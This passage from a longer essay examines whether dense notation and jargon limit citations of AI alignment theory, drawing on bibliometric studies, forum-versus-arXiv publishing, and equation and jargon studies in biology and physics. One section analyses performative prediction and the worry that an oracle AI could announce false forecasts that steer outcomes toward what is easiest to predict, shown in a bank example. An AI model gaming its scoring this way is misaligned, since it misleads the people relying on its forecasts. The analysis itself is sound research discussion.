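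Standard notation and familiar definitions also attracted very few outsiders in the first five years of work on debate. In Li and colleagues' survey of theoretical work on AI debate from 2018 to 2025, nearly every paper is by Irving, Christiano, Barnes or Irving's later co-authors. The exception is a 2023 paper by Chen, Foster, Hazan and Angelica Chen, which presents learning algorithms for games with very large numbers of moves. Most of the outside work came in 2026, when capable language models had made oversight an urgent problem and more money was available. The familiar definitions probably helped these newcomers prove results soon after they arrived.

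## Citation counts, missed citations and studies of readability

Citation counts would be a poor way to compare how widely people use these theories, because the theories differ in age and in where they were published. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem came out nine years after logical induction. The first debate paper came from OpenAI, while Payor's lemma and most of the early work on infra-Bayesianism appeared as forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly. Citation counts also depend on a paper's topic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda of practical research problems, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to a comment on *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post about collaboration in the field. The commenter expected that many of those papers would have little to do with safety.

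Citation counts also include passing mentions, which can be distinguished from real use only by reading the citing papers. People who study the field have mostly avoided these problems. *What holds AI safety together* considered using citations but found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age, and judged the meaning of a citation much more ambiguous than that of co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, chose co-authorship for similar reasons.

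A low share of outside citations would also need to be compared with a baseline. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined 792,018 citations to papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, made within three years of publication. Only 20.6 percent of the citing works were outside core AI, so a theory that drew four fifths of its citations from AI researchers would be typical. However, this figure does not distinguish alignment researchers from other AI researchers.

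### Where the theory appears

Kirchner and colleagues' survey, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), covered 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. Theoretical work tended to be on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a database of papers will miss more of the theory than of the experiments. In another 2022 survey, which *Unintentional AI safety research* cites, about half of the respondents said they shared research mainly on the forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it leaves out preprints and forum posts.

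The major machine learning conferences publish very little work on agent foundations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. It counted 2,328 as safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. The low number is weak evidence that the theorists' writing is to blame, because two topics that don't depend on unfamiliar mathematics had even fewer papers. There were 9 on AI control, which is about using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Each paper got only one label, based on its title and abstract, so some work may have been counted under other topics. The count also leaves out TARK, where the short version of the logical induction paper appeared.

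Many mainstream researchers entered safety research over this period, but most worked on parts of it other than formal alignment theory. Accepted safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in the first two conferences of 2026. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did.

The number of theorists also stopped keeping pace with the field's growth. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists 323 events in the field's history, such as new organisations, grants and publications. Foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of the events before 2014 and 6 percent from 2024 onwards. The 67 percent figure is based on nine events, and the category includes forecasting and broad strategy as well as agent foundations. But the post also records that donors lost interest in abstract theory once large language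 models arrived, and that MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. A readable theory will still collect few citations if funders stop paying the people most likely to build on it.

### Groups that ignore each other

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics (the study of fairness and present-day harms). They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and that about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between them. The 83.1 percent figure makes the separation look cleaner than it is, because the classification put 51 percent of the authors in the network in a mixed category. The network also leaves out preprints and authors with only one paper.

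In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers engaged with the other community. They found that 95.4 percent did not engage with its positions, 72 papers acknowledged it without really dealing with its ideas, 59 tried to connect the two communities, and 32 were openly hostile. They warn that when communities work in parallel, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them.

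Unfamiliar notation can explain little of this divide, because most of the disagreement is over which harms matter and what counts as evidence. Two groups can find each other's papers easy to read and still not cite them. Within the safety community, researchers appear well connected. In the hand-picked sample of 200 papers behind *What holds AI safety together*, more than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single network of co-authors. Readers objected that the sample was small and reflected what the compilers of a few reading lists considered important.

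Weak checking also occurs outside formal theory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot in which one person coded ten alignment papers, including papers on interpretability and on training from human feedback. None had been independently verified. The 2026 paper concludes that independent verification is not common, because the 95 percent confidence interval for zero cases out of ten has an upper end of 27.8 percent. This conclusion holds only if the ten papers are representative and the coder judged them correctly.

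### Would it help to put posts on arXiv?

Some alignment researchers argue that many forum posts belong on arXiv, where Google Scholar would find them, newsletters could cover them, and later readers might see them cited and cite them too. The evidence that this works is a few anecdotes. One researcher helped turn a forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, into a paper that received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more later. Two other papers that the same researcher helped move from the forum to arXiv had no recorded citations the year after they appeared.

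Even the successful case is hard to interpret because of the rewriting. The Goodhart paper took about a hundred hours beyond the original post, and some of that time went into new arguments and diagrams. Someone else spent less than 20 hours writing a post about why people work on agent foundations, then 89 hours turning it into a paper. A collaborator who spent another 20 to 60 hours on it thought the added references and figures were worth having but saw no real value in the more scholarly style.

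arXiv doesn't accept everything either. Its moderators rejected a well-regarded post about how neural networks learn for being a blog post, and rejected it again after the author had it properly typeset.

In the comments on *Publish or perish*, one reader argued that some important technical work can't easily be explained to people with no stake in the subject, and that losing it would be very bad. The reply was that researchers write poor forum posts, and that a clearer post would take little extra work to submit to a conference. A former neuroscientist thought academics should instead move towards blog posts, because experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public, where everyone can learn from the comments.

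### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Alignment theorists and machine-learning researchers have both studied predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose that the chance of a bank failing is 10 percent plus 0.6 times whatever chance a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces p, the true chance is

q = 0.1 + 0.6p.

The forecast is accurate only if it is 25 percent. A forecaster who starts at zero and keeps revising the forecast to match the latest failure rate will announce 10 percent, then 16, then 19.6, and gradually approach 25.

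But accuracy does not give the best score. With squared error, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p².

An accurate forecast of 25 percent has a loss of 0.1875. Announcing zero calms the depositors, which lowers the true chance to 10 percent and makes the outcome easier to predict. The zero forecast is therefore false, but its loss is only 0.1.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such cases, which they called "performative prediction". They distinguished stable models, which best fit the data their own use produces, from models that have the lowest loss after accounting for their influence on the data. They proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. In the bank example the response is 0.6, and any response below 1 is weak enough.

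Alignment theorists have worried that an AI that only answers questions, which they call an oracle, might learn to give answers that steer the world toward whatever is easiest to predict. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference, suggested scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Demski explored the danger in a 2019 story about a prediction machine.

Someone searching for "oracle" or "self-fulfilling prophecy" would not find work on "performative prediction", or vice versa, however clearly each side wrote. *Math-Aware Search Engines* (2016) repeats an old remark that rederiving a moderately difficult mathematical result is easier than finding it in the literature. Searching by formula can get around another field's jargon, but it would not have helped much here because much of the alignment writing was prose.

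In 2023 Oesterheld, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality, and three colleagues connected the two lines of work. They used the machine-learning term and asked the oracle question of whether a scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts still does so when forecasts affect outcomes. In general it does not, as in the bank example. Only people who knew both literatures could make the connection, but they did not need either one to be rewritten first.

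### Equations in biology

Other sciences offer larger samples for testing whether difficult presentation reduces a paper's readership. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) studied all 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading ecology and evolution journals. They compared the number of equations per page, counting only those set on their own lines, with citations up to 2011. They excluded self-citations and controlled for length and journal. They classified a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a suitable sense. This rule was correct for 84.5 percent of a sample of 200.

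The table gives the estimated change in citations for each extra equation per page, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Citations from | Equations in the main text | Equations in an appendix |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −28% (−43 to −8) | −1% (−35 to +52) |
| Non-theoretical papers | −35% (−50 to −16) | +7% (−32 to +70) |
| Theoretical papers | −4% (−27 to +26) | −2% (−40 to +61) |

Theorists seem not to have been put off by the equations, but other researchers cited the equation-dense papers less. This is roughly what one would expect of a theory that only insiders can use. Fawcett and Higginson recommended explaining equations more fully and moving the less important ones to an appendix. But the intervals for appendix equations are so wide that the data are also consistent with a sizeable drop in citations.

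The size of the main effect is less certain than the percentages make it seem. In the statistical model, the penalty varies with a paper's length, and judging by the model's other numbers, the 28 percent applies to a hypothetical paper of zero pages. For a ten-page paper, the penalty would be about 12 percent (0.72 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 0.88).

James Gibbons answered in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater* (2012). He repeated the analysis but let the effect differ between journals, which fitted the data better. In this version, more equations went with more citations in *The American Naturalist*, the most theoretical of the three journals. He also pointed out that the overall pattern could arise because biologists struggle with technical writing or because they are less interested in theory, perhaps sensibly, since most proposed theories are wrong. Papers with more theory usually have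 more equations, so citation data can't separate these explanations without an independent measure of theoretical content. The same problem affects any citation count for alignment theory.

Andrew Fernandes objected in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists* (2012) that equations are often the clearest way to state an idea, and that papers without them might be unintelligible even to experts. He also doubted that citations measure understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had more than 32,000 citations, yet its users commonly misread one of its main statistics. Chitnis and Smith (2012) put part of the responsibility on readers, who they thought should match the author's effort.

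### Equations in physics

If poor mathematical training causes the penalty, it should be smaller among physicists. In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) examined the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, from 2005 and 2010. These articles run to about four pages and have no appendices, so length matters less. Average citations fell slightly as equations became denser, but the decline was well within the error bars, so Kollmer and colleagues dismissed it. They also noted that the two most cited papers in the biology sample were full of equations.

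Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, replied that these error bars were the wrong test. The bars showed how much individual papers differ, not how uncertain the average is. If 400 papers have citation counts with a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of their average is 40/√400 = 2. In their formal analysis of the physics data, each extra equation per page was associated with 6 percent fewer citations. The figure rose to 8 percent among papers with fewer than 100 citations, though selecting papers by citation count makes that number hard to interpret.

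They also predicted that 45 equation-heavy papers would together have gained 476 citations, 17 percent of their total, with half the density of equations. This prediction treats the correlation as a cause, but a letter proposing a new theory differs from one announcing a measurement in much more than its equations. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, maintained that the data were too noisy to show that mathematics was to blame.

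The smaller effect fits the idea that training matters. But both teams counted equations without checking whether the symbols were standard, so their results are evidence about mathematical density and only indirectly about invented notation.

### Jargon

Studies of vocabulary are more relevant to the complaint that alignment theory is hard to read. In *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) analyzed 21,486 articles about caves. According to *Jargon in Science*, a copy of a news story about the study, they chose cave research because it involves anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists, who each bring their own terms. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had significantly fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola concluded that authors should keep jargon out of titles and abstracts, where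 readers decide whether to read on.

This is also a correlation. A paper with a title full of specialist terms may address a narrow question and attract few citations however it was worded. Plain writing is also not reliably associated with more citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice on abstracts across several disciplines and found that following half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations.

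Part of the disagreement may come from adding all citations together. Papers with more jargon get more total citations in some fields and fewer in others, but they nearly always have less influence outside their own discipline. Specialists may search for the terms that put other readers off. For a term such as "infradistribution", it would therefore be useful to compare citations from people who already work on infra-Bayesianism with citations from learning theorists who don't, before and after Kosoy began writing about credal sets and bandits.
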